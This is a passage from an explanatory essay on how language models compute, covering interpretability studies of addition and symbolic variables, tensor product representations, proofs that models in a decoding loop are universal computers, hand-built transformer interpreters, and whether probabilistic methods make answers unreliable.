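About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on calculations that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on calculations that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules that applied to a particular calculation, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

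A third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts and followed how these patterns affect one another. One path in the model estimates the answer as roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

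### Do these accounts conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so differences in how models add can't fully explain why these findings conflict.

A better explanation is that the two studies looked at different parts of the same process. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the full list of values that one layer passes to the next, while Nikankin and colleagues looked at neurons one at a time. If a neuron responds only to the dial with ten numbers, and is active when the total's position on that dial is near 5, someone who examined it alone would describe it as a rule about last digits. A neuron that responds to the straight line would look like a rule about a range, such as 150 to 180.

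Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results support this. The activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, as expected if they use the dials. Replacing the neurons with formulas based on these periods kept about 75% of the performance. The two paths in Claude also fit, because the small dial gives the last digit, and the large dial and the line give the rough size.

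The fit isn't perfect. Nikankin and colleagues say that periodic patterns are only part of what they found, and other rules could account for the missing 25%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock may be one of several methods. The total's position on the clocks affected the answer less in Llama than in the other two models.

The word "algorithm" is still in dispute. Nikankin and colleagues think a real algorithm would work for every sum, whereas Llama 3 8B gets some wrong. They found that the model doesn't fail for lack of relevant rules. More of the neurons that implement those rules were active in failed calculations than in successful ones, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. Making some errors doesn't seem like a good reason to deny that the model has a method, any more than it would be for a slide rule.

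The method's narrow scope is a better reason for caution. The schoolbook rules for addition work on numbers of any length, but the clocks apply only to numbers that fit into one token, so a model needs something else to join the pieces of a longer number. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Google's Gemma 2, which reads each digit separately, must need extra steps even for small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues likewise say their conclusions might not hold for such models.

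So these language models contain a procedure for adding small numbers. Unlike the one children learn, it doesn't use carries.

### Variables

A method that uses angles doesn't need symbols, so a better test for symbols is whether a network has anything like the *x* in algebra, which can stand for any number. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama 3 70B.

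Researchers gave Llama patterns made from randomly chosen words. A prompt might contain "moon rug moon" and "tin bus tin", followed by "pen leaf". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "pen". If the examples had been "moon rug rug" and "tin bus bus", the pattern would be ABB and the next word should be "leaf". Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, because the words are random. After two examples, Llama completed 95% of the patterns correctly. Psychologists had already used patterns like these to argue that seven-month-old babies can process symbols.

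Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three kinds of attention head. (An attention head is a component that brings information from one token's position to another's.) They work in sequence:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example. At the second "moon" in "moon rug moon", they register that this word matches the first one, so it is an A.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict that another A comes next.
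3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

The last step is what any computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

The main experiment used pairs of prompts with examples such as "moon rug moon" and "rug moon moon". Both end in "moon", but "moon" is A in the first and B in the second. Yang and colleagues took the early heads' output at the final "moon" in one prompt and put it into the other. The model's scores moved towards the answer for the other pattern. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the heads' output must have carried information about its role.

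They also found that removing the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had the same effect only once almost all of them were gone.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a stochastic parrot, at least for this task, because there are no familiar sequences of these words to stitch together. But the variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head also carries some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

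### Cats chase dogs

Smolensky himself has now helped to test whether networks learn tensor products. He worked with Tom McCoy, who had also led the research on ciphers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to replace a network's internal values with the output of one formula:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The formula keeps track of word order, which is lost if the values for each word are just added up. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (3, 1) and "dogs" is (2, 5). "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (6, 8), so the network couldn't tell from the sum who is chasing whom.

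Smolensky's solution is to combine each word, called a filler (f), with its position in the sentence, called a role (r). Let the subject be (1, 0, 0), the verb (0, 1, 0) and the object (0, 0, 1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. For "cats" as the subject, this gives a grid with 1 and 2 in the first column and zeros everywhere else. Adding the grids for all three words gives:

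| Sentence | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 5 |
| dogs chase cats | 2, 5 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different values but are still made from the same parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

The rest of the formula turns the grid into a list as long as the network's own, which may have thousands of numbers. W is a set of weights that mixes the entries of the grid, and b is a fixed list added every time. After the mixing, no single number represents "cats" or "subject", but later layers can undo the mixing to recover the structure.

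To test a network, McCoy and colleagues first decide what the fillers and roles might be. They then adjust the numbers in the formula until its output is as close as possible to the network's real values. Finally, they replace those values with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answers. They began with small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the networks still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time.

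They next tested seven language models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They looked only at the values for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, where a model can gather information about everything before it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula worked perfectly. But a separate network, trained to reconstruct the sentence, read these values, so the result shows that the structure is present in the language models, but not that they use it.

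For better evidence on that point, McCoy and colleagues studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail. They gave it six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, including working out sums like 7 + −6 × 3 and turning active sentences into passive ones. This time they replaced the values in all 25 layers for every token that varied between questions, and let GPT-OSS write the answer itself. Its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

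The researchers could also use the formula to edit part of a sentence inside the model. Suppose the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They would subtract the formula's values for "clever" as a description of the subject and add its values for "clever" as a description of the object. The model should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98.0% of the time.

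Edits to arithmetic worked almost as well. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the network should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average for all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

These experiments examine how GPT-OSS stores a question but not how it finds the answer. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. Their formula shows that the model keeps track of which numbers to multiply and which to add, but not how it multiplies them.

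### Could the method be creating the structure?

Sutter and colleagues found algorithms even in untrained models when they used their most flexible translations, so the tensor product method might also create what it finds.

The formula is much less flexible than those translations, and it often fails. For the networks that reverse lists, it fitted badly when the roles counted only from the left. Another scheme, which defined each letter's role by its neighbours, did worse even though it had 729 possible roles instead of 21, and so many more numbers to adjust. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. A formula without positions worked well for those networks, which suggests that the method doesn't simply impose positions on everything.

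They also tested the formula on combinations that were not used to fit it. For example, they could fit it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then test it on sentences in which it was. If the network handled every pairing of word and position as a separate item, the formula would do no better than chance on new pairings, which is one in six when there are three of them. It did much better than chance for almost all the networks.

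GPT-OSS was an exception when doing arithmetic, which is where we would most expect a symbol system to treat a 3 the same way wherever it appears. The evidence that GPT-OSS has such a system is therefore weaker for arithmetic, though the failure doesn't prove that it has none.

The method is also limited to structures that the researchers think of, because they choose the roles in advance. A scheme with more detail than the network uses can also fit perfectly. For instance, if a network tracked positions only from the left, roles that give positions from both ends would still fit. A good fit is therefore evidence that the network uses fillers and roles, but not that it uses exactly the ones the researchers chose.

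It is also not known why almost one edit in ten fails. The difference between the network and the formula could be noise, or it could be useful, such as for handling parts of language that don't follow neat rules. One result suggests that at least some of it is noise. The separate network correctly reconstructed 71% of sentences with more complicated grammar from the values in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% from the formula's output, although it had learned only from the real values. So the formula seems to be a cleaner version of what the model was already doing.

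McCoy and colleagues think this supports Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that ordinary computers are approximate too, since the voltage for a 1 is never exactly five volts. But a computer's circuits continually correct each voltage, so small errors don't build up.

Whether language models do anything similar between layers is an open question. They do it between tokens, because decoding turns a long list of imprecise values into one definite token. For example, once the model has written "68", the next step starts from exactly 68, however imprecise the calculation that produced it.

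### Where the symbols come from

Networks often fail on new combinations, which is puzzling if their representations are so orderly. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to work out the meanings of sentences. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this kind of failure in mind. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might learn orderly representations only for combinations in its training data.

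That would make the training data very important. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They calculated a network's average internal values for each pattern, then swapped one average for the other while the network was working on a new example. If the network has a general variable for the role, it should switch to the other pattern's answer. Li and Webb call the share of cases where it switches the flip rate.

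| What they varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Words that always had the same role | About 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Nearly 100% with 500 |
| Number of patterns (vocabulary of 100) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

When every word always had the same role, the networks got nearly all the ordinary test questions right, but they could do so by learning which words were As and which were Bs. Those with small vocabularies failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a shortcut and developed proper variables only after much more training.

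The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train. So the variables in Llama may not be due to attention, which lets a network look up information at one position and use it at another.

Large language models learn from a much messier mixture of data, so these results may not carry over exactly. The small networks also reproduced only the first of the three kinds of head in Llama, and they applied the pattern to new words in a different way. Still, the results suggest an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A network's design doesn't guarantee systematic structure, but training can produce it if the data are too varied for shortcuts to work. The results would also explain why the same model might follow a rule for one kind of problem and use a shortcut for another.

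### Do minds need symbols?

People used symbols to produce much of the data. Language has grammar, and computer code and mathematics have even stricter rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this shows where symbols belong in an explanation of the mind.

Griffiths and colleagues use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. To explain how birds fly, we can describe the aerodynamic problem that any flying thing has to solve, or the feathers and muscles birds use to solve it. Griffiths and colleagues think symbol systems such as logic and grammar are good descriptions of the problems that minds and networks face, but they doubt that symbols are also the best description of how either one solves them.

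The traditional evidence that the human mind uses symbols is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, say things that nobody has said before, and learn rules from a few examples. Neural networks can now do these things too. Even with GPT-2, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. So Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities no longer show that human thought relies on symbols. They accept that large differences between people and models remain. For example, language models learn from trillions of words, while people need something like 10 million to 100 million.

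Their argument works only if networks do these things without symbols. The experiments on Llama and GPT-OSS make that doubtful, at least for some tasks. McCoy and Taylor Webb, who worked on those experiments, also co-wrote *Whither symbols*, which explicitly leaves open the possibility that networks succeed by implementing symbol systems. If networks become systematic only when they develop approximate symbols, then systematic thought in people is some evidence for symbols after all.

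Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires symbols could still be true in the same way, but only if "symbols" includes variables that still carry traces of particular words and structures that respond correctly to about nine edits in ten. These are much less exact than the symbols Newell and Simon had in mind.

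## Are language models a new kind of computer?

A model with an addition routine can compute sums, but people usually use "computer" to mean a machine that runs whatever program they give it. Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine can do this for every algorithm. His universal machine reads a description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. A laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, but a pocket calculator isn't. Several computer scientists now put language models in the same class as laptops and say that people program the models in ordinary language.

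### Prompts as programs

In a June 2025 talk, Karpathy used "Software 1.0" for code that people write, "Software 2.0" for the weights of a neural network, and "Software 3.0" for the prompts that people give to a language model. To separate favourable reviews of its products from unfavourable ones, a company could write a program that looks for words like "broken", train a small network on thousands of labelled reviews, or ask a language model to sort the reviews and show it a few examples. With the language model, the program is a paragraph of English. Karpathy compared the model to an operating system, and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) to a computer's working memory.

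*Virtual Machinations* (2024), by the programming-language designer Erik Meijer, makes a more detailed comparison. His "neural computer" is a language model that can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. The context is the computer's memory, and the tools are its instruction set. Software that fetches relevant documents into the context does the job of virtual memory, which moves data between a computer's disk and its RAM. The software around the model works like a control unit, because whenever the model writes a tool call, this software stops the model, runs the tool and inserts the result. The model is a branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instruction comes next.

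Meijer points out that an ordinary branch predictor guesses the next instruction of a program that already exists, whereas a language model generates the program as it goes. When a processor guesses wrong, it discards the work and loses a few billionths of a second, and the program still gives the same result, but when a model picks the wrong tool, that tool runs.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, put the idea in a historical frame. They divide computing into three ages, each with its own instructions, processor and memory:

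| Age | Instructions | Processor | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A book of rules | A person | Paper |
| Formal | A written program | A chip | RAM |
| Language model | A prompt | The model, decoding one token after another | The text so far |

A February 2026 post by MIT's Poggio Lab goes further and concludes that the transformer, the attention-based network design behind most large language models, is a computer's cycle and not merely a simulation of one. The post bases this conclusion on describing attention as a step that fetches data and the layers after it as a processor.

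These comparisons are suggestive, but the arguments about rocks and walls showed how easily someone can describe an object as a computer by relabelling its parts. Lewandowski and colleagues also offer a proof.

### A universal machine made of 1,857 rules

The proof uses a Lag system, a simple kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the version used here reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Decoding is similar, because a language model also reads a string and adds to the end of it.

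Nine rules are enough for a Lag system that carries in binary arithmetic. In binary, 7 is 0111. To add 1, we can raise the last digit to 2, which isn't a proper binary digit, and let the system remove it. The table gives the symbol to add to the end of the string:

| First symbol | If the second is 0 | If the second is 1 | If the second is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
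| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Starting from 0112, the system reads 01, adds a 0 to the end and deletes the first 0, which leaves 1120. Reading 11 then gives 1201, reading 12 gives 2012, and reading 20 gives 0120. These four steps take the system through the whole string once and move the 2 one place to the left. A second round gives 0200 and a third gives 1000, which is 8 in binary. The same nine rules work for binary numbers of any length, as long as they start with a 0.

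Lewandowski and colleagues built a universal Lag system by translating a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which earlier researchers had proved universal. The resulting system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, so the string can grow and the system never runs out of memory.

They then had Meta's Llama 4 apply the rules. They gave every symbol a code of two tokens and wrote a fixed prompt that lists the whole rule set. At each step, ordinary software takes the first two symbols of the string, sends them to the model after the fixed prompt, and adds the model's reply to the end. An automated search kept revising the prompt in response to the rules the model got wrong, until Llama 4 got all 1,857 right at temperature zero. The argument is then:

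1. The Lag system can carry out any algorithm on any input.
2. Each of its steps applies one of 1,857 rules.
3. With the fixed prompt, Llama 4 gives the right output for every rule.
4. Therefore Llama 4, run in this loop, can carry out any algorithm on any input.

Testing a program on some inputs doesn't normally prove anything about the rest, but it does here. The model's input is always the fixed prompt and one of 1,857 pairs, so the tests cover every possible case.

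### What the proof assumes

The string must be able to grow without limit. This is a normal idealisation, since no real computer has unlimited memory, but it means the memory is outside the model. In the proof, the surrounding software keeps the whole string and passes the model two symbols at a time, whereas in ordinary use a model loses the beginning of the text once its context window is full.

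The proof also assumes that the model never makes a mistake. Lewandowski and colleagues fixed every source of randomness they could, so that a rule that worked once would always work. If the model instead slipped once in a million steps on average, it would get through a run of a million steps without error only about 37% of the time. (Commercial services don't always give the same reply to the same prompt, even at temperature zero.)

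A bigger doubt is how much the model contributes. Because the prompt contains the rules, Llama 4 only has to find the right line in a list and copy its output. A plain table of 1,857 rows would be just as universal in the same loop, and far faster. The proof still holds, since a laptop's processor also works by repeating very simple steps. But we can learn little from it about whether a model can solve a problem when the prompt doesn't supply a method.

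Lewandowski and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that failures like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, where models subtracted the small kiwis, can't be due to inherent computational limits, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour. That is true, but the prompt might have to spell out the entire algorithm in code for a 15-state machine. Success with such a prompt would show only that the model can follow instructions.

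The proof weakens the common argument that language models don't compute because they only manipulate text. A Lag system also only manipulates text, adding and deleting symbols without regard to what they stand for, yet it can carry out any algorithm. Critics therefore have to make the narrower claim that a language model manipulates text by the wrong rules, ones based on what is likely rather than on what the problem requires.

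### Untrained networks

Lewandowski and colleagues then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights. In place of a prompt, they trained two extra networks, an encoder that turns each of the 249 symbols into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns lists of numbers back into symbols. They adjusted only the encoder and decoder until the random network between them produced the right output for all 1,857 rules.

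The researchers tried three designs, including an attention network and a recurrent network, with 30 sets of random weights. Every run succeeded when the lists had 64 numbers, and some needed only about a thousand rounds of training. So universality is easy to achieve, and it can't be what makes a trained model useful, because a random network has it too.

Lewandowski and colleagues say that training improves programmability, or how easily a user can find an input that makes the system carry out a chosen procedure. A user who wants Llama 4 to follow a list of rules can write the list in the prompt, but getting a random network to follow it requires training an encoder and a decoder first.

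But the encoder and decoder may be doing most of the computation. They can't be doing all of it, because the encoder receives only one symbol at a time and each rule depends on two, so the random network has to combine them. However, nobody chose the random weights to suit the Lag system, so all the information about the rules must have come from training the encoder and decoder. The codes for 249 symbols, with 64 numbers each, amount to about 16,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to store the rule table's roughly 15,000 bits. Training also used every rule, so the result doesn't show that the system could handle a rule left out of training.

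The random network mixes two codes in a fixed, complicated way, and training finds codes for which the mixture gives the correct result. Sutter and colleagues did something similar when they used a powerful translation to find an algorithm in an untrained model. Lewandowski and colleagues, however, want to show only that the whole arrangement is universal, which it is.

Their account of training seems incomplete, though. If training only made existing abilities easier to reach, the prompt would have to contain the procedure. But a user who types "17 × 24 =" supplies no procedure. The model's method is in its weights, like the clocks that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for addition. A prompt like this is less like a program than like a command that runs a program already installed by training.

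### What a model can do in a single pass

Universality depends on the loop. If a model has to answer at once, in a single pass through the network, its abilities are much more limited. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the limit in 2023, and Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, restates it. A single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The circuit can have more gates for longer inputs, but the longest path from input to output must always pass through the same number of them. (The result also assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision.)

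Circuits of this kind can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length. A network with the right weights could multiply 473 by 45 in one pass, so the limit doesn't explain why a small Qwen model got the answer wrong.

The limit matters for problems in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five different cups are in a row and we want to know their order after a long list of swaps. A circuit could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few once the list is long enough. Complexity theorists expect that no other method avoids this problem, although that rests on a conjecture.

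Chain of thought removes the limit. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest line. Every new token adds another pass through the network, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the text.

Researchers have known for several years that a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, but the simulations were very slow. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach data, whereas an ordinary computer can go straight to any address in its memory. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer takes about t² tokens when it is translated for a Turing machine and then run as a chain of thought.

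*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can use far fewer tokens by imitating an ordinary computer directly. Whenever the program stores a value, the model writes the address and the value into its chain of thought. To read the value later, the model uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps. Ignoring constant factors, this method reduces the number of tokens needed from roughly 400 trillion to roughly 500 million.

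The proof requires some changes to a standard transformer. One version makes the layers slightly wider as the input gets longer, and another adds a recurrent layer. More importantly, Li and colleagues prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text would find them.

### Building a computer into the weights

Researchers can also write a transformer's weights by hand instead of training it. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. The transformer runs in a loop, and its input sequence holds both instructions and data.

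On 11 March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced a faster version that can run any C program for millions of steps. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, explains that the company built an interpreter into the weights of a small seven-layer transformer. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, and this one runs WebAssembly, a low-level language that programmers can translate C into. To work out 3 + 5, the transformer reads instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. It writes 3, 5 and 8 as it carries out these instructions, then stops.

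The interpreter's memory is the text it has already written, so it needs a way to find the value it last stored at a given address. Each entry for an address j carries the pair of numbers (2j, −j²). To look up address i, the network multiplies these by i and 1 and adds the results:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j = i. For address 5, the entries for addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Because each entry has only two numbers, we can treat it as a point in a plane and use a standard geometric method to find the highest score without checking every point. After a million entries, that takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

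According to Tzamos, the system produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the system carries out at least 6,000 instructions a second, compared with billions on a laptop. The system's advantage over calling a normal program is that every step appears in the model's own output.

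The idea has had one small independent test. Percepta published its article without code or weights, so a software architect with no background in machine learning had an AI system rebuild the design from the description. @austegard.com reports in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* that the rebuilt transformer had 12 instructions and 964 hand-set weights. Its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers. The test confirms that the method works, but not that Percepta's system is as fast or reliable as the company says.

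The same project also tried to train a transformer to run programs instead of setting its weights by hand. That transformer learned when to add but struggled to learn how to add, and at best it got 39 of 50 test programs completely right. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* describes a more successful experiment from 2026, in which a transformer learned to run programs in a small language called MicroPy by predicting the next token in records of random programs. It got every token right on programs written by people, as long as they fitted into its context window.

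These transformers aren't language models in the usual sense, because none of them learned English. Tzamos exaggerates in saying that even multiplying two numbers is "nearly impossible" for language models without tools. Percepta's system doesn't fix their arithmetic, because it is a separate machine, though its design is similar.

Sah comes closer to combining the two. He wrote the weights for a calculator and added them to two pretrained language models, without any training examples. On 1,200 calculations with numbers of up to six digits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B went from 15.7% correct to 97.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B from 47.3% to 99.5%. Ordinary further training on 12,800 examples got the two models to only 42.2% and 61.7% on problems of the same kind. The calculator makes up less than 0.06% of the weights, and the models did about as well as before on tests of reading and reasoning.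 Other projects have built things such as a general processor and a file system into Qwen models, according to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026).

These systems show that a model that predicts the next token can compute exactly. If the weights are right, the correct digit gets nearly all the probability. The systems are weaker evidence that language models are a new kind of computer. A programmer worked out the rules in advance and put them in, so what Sah added to Granite and Qwen is a conventional kind of computer.

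### What users want from a computer

A useful computer needs more than the ability to run any algorithm in principle. In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a network that could take over the whole job of a computer. It must be universal, be programmable, behave consistently unless someone reprograms it, and have advantages that conventional computers lack.

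Their own prototypes are far from this. They are video models that draw what a computer screen should show next, and are bad at arithmetic. Rewriting the prompts raised the score on one set of problems from 4% to 83%, but Zhuge and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can draw what they are told to draw well, not that they can reason. The four conditions are more useful than the prototypes because we can apply them to language models.

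A language model meets the first condition only if something gives it memory that can keep growing. Zhuge and colleagues also want practical evidence that the same system can carry out longer procedures when it gets more memory. The evidence so far is mixed. The reasoning models of mid-2025 failed on the Tower of Hanoi well before they ran out of space, whereas the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 wrote an average of 30 million tokens each.

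To be programmable in this sense, a system must let users install routines through their input, then call them later and combine them with others. Language models do this quite well within one conversation. For example, a user can explain an invoice format once and then ask for ten invoices that follow it. When the conversation ends, the routine is lost unless other software has saved the text and adds it to the next prompt. In that case, a conventional computer stores the program, and the language model has to read it again each time.

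Consistency is the hardest condition. Zhuge and colleagues distinguish running a system from updating it, and say that ordinary use should never change what it does. Language models do very well in one respect, because using a model doesn't change its weights. But everything in the context can affect everything that comes after it. Several language models changed their answer to a problem that required adding 44, 58 and 88 when it included a remark about small kiwis. Typing the same remark into a spreadsheet, in the cell next to the sum, wouldn't change the total. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

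In Meijer's example, the model calls a weather tool, which reports that the temperature in Palo Alto is 10,000°F. The model may treat this as an error and give the user 100°F instead. A sensible person might do the same, but a processor that silently corrected its data would be useless. Meijer's solution is to hide the data from the model, which makes the system more reliable by giving the model less to do. The tool's result goes into a named variable, the model writes only the name, and the surrounding software fills in the value for the user.

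Developers also replace models. Lewandowski and colleagues first proved their result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google has since retired that model, so nobody outside the company can check the proof. They had to redo it with Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. A company that builds its business on prompts for a commercial model has a similar problem, because a prompt that works on one model may not work on its successor.

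Language models do best on the fourth condition. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that makes a complaint more polite without weakening it, but a language model can do it when asked in those words. Zhuge and colleagues note that no earlier system could reliably interpret ordinary language across so many subjects. People who call language models a new kind of computer usually mean this ability. It is a real difference, but it comes from what the models learned and not from universality.

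### Programming in English

In a note from the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programming in natural language would be a mistake even if machines could manage it. He said that formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense that is hard to avoid in ordinary prose, so people are wrong to think of it as a burden. He thought that Greek mathematics stopped advancing because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern mathematics became possible when people such as Viète and Descartes developed better symbols.

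For example, "the average of 3 and 5 times 2" could mean 8 or 6.5, depending on whether we double the average or only the 5. Someone who writes the calculation in Python has to specify which, but someone who writes it in English may never notice the ambiguity, and the model will resolve it for them.

One reply to Dijkstra is that most software already starts as a description in ordinary language. A manager explains what the payroll program should do, and a programmer turns this into code. If a language model does the programmer's part, the program is still written in formal notation, which people can read and test. This is a good answer for software, but much of Dijkstra's point still stands, because the exactness comes from the code.

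People turn to formal languages when exactness matters, which also supports Dijkstra. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, not in English. Even the prompt for Llama 4 is largely a table of 1,857 formal rules. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that natural language can't easily match the precision of a formal system, and Meijer ends up proposing a restricted form of logic programming, set inside English comments.

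Dijkstra's argument is much weaker when a request can't be made exact. No notation defines a polite letter, and forcing the user to invent one wouldn't rule out any nonsense.

A related objection concerns compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. Enthusiasts often say that prompts are the next step after languages like C and Python, which freed programmers from writing those instructions by hand. But a compiler has to preserve meaning. If M(p) is what the rules of the language say that program p does, and C(p) is the compiled version, then for every input x

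run(C(p), x) = M(p)(x)

If a compiled program behaves differently from what the programming language's rules specify for its source code, the compiler has a bug. No such rules determine what a model should do with a prompt. We can see what one model does with it, but another model may do something else without either breaking a rule.

The usual answer is that this exaggerates the difference between programming languages and English. Programming languages leave some things open too. If a C program adds the results of two functions that each print a message, the language doesn't fix which function runs first, so two correct compilers can produce programs that print the messages in different orders. And English sentences have meanings, so we can tell that some answers are wrong without a language standard. If someone asks a model for the prime numbers below 20 and its list includes 9, the model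 has made a mistake.

That answer works for prompts like the one about primes, because the request determines the result. It doesn't work for "write a program to manage our bookings", which thousands of different programs would satisfy, including some that would let two people book the same room. A programmer can look up the short list of details that the rules of C leave open, but no such list exists for a prompt, which leaves open whatever its author didn't think of. A prompt is closer to a customer's instructions to a builder than to source code, because the customer has to specify the details that matter to them or check the plans.

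## Does a probabilistic method make answers unreliable?

A language model produces its answer from probabilities even when the prompt specifies everything that matters. Many people think this alone makes the answer untrustworthy, and Emily Bender's comparison of a language model to a Magic 8 Ball relies on the same idea.

People call a system probabilistic for several reasons. It may make random choices, or it may give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness switched off. Or it may lack the information to settle a question and can only rate some answers as more likely than others. A system can have any one of these features without the others, and they affect reliability in different ways.

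### Random choices

Software that encrypts messages often needs prime numbers with hundreds of digits. The usual way to check whether such a number is prime is the Miller–Rabin test, which depends on random choices.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, the program halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2 and finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes. Otherwise the program squares the remainder, divides by n, and keeps the new remainder, repeating this until it gets n − 1, in which case n passes, or reaches the limit on squarings. If it halved n − 1 k times, the limit is k − 1. A prime number passes for every choice of a.

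The number 25, for example, isn't prime. Halving 24 three times gives 3. If the program picks 7, then 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 25. Squaring 18 gives 324, which leaves 24, so 25 wrongly passes. If it picks 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 fails and can't be prime. Of the 22 numbers that the program could pick, only 7 and 18 give the wrong result.

Mathematicians have proved that for any number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the possible choices are misleading. If the program makes k independent choices, then

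P(a non-prime passes all k rounds) ≤ 4^(−k)

For ten rounds that is less than one in a million, and for twenty it is less than one in a trillion. By contrast, a program that only tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 uses no randomness, and it will report that 121 is prime every time anyone asks. (It is 11 × 11.)

A probabilistic method can be reliable if someone can prove how often it gives a wrong answer. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's answers. Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't reduce the chance of error by a known factor, because all ten answers come from the same weights and may share a mistake.

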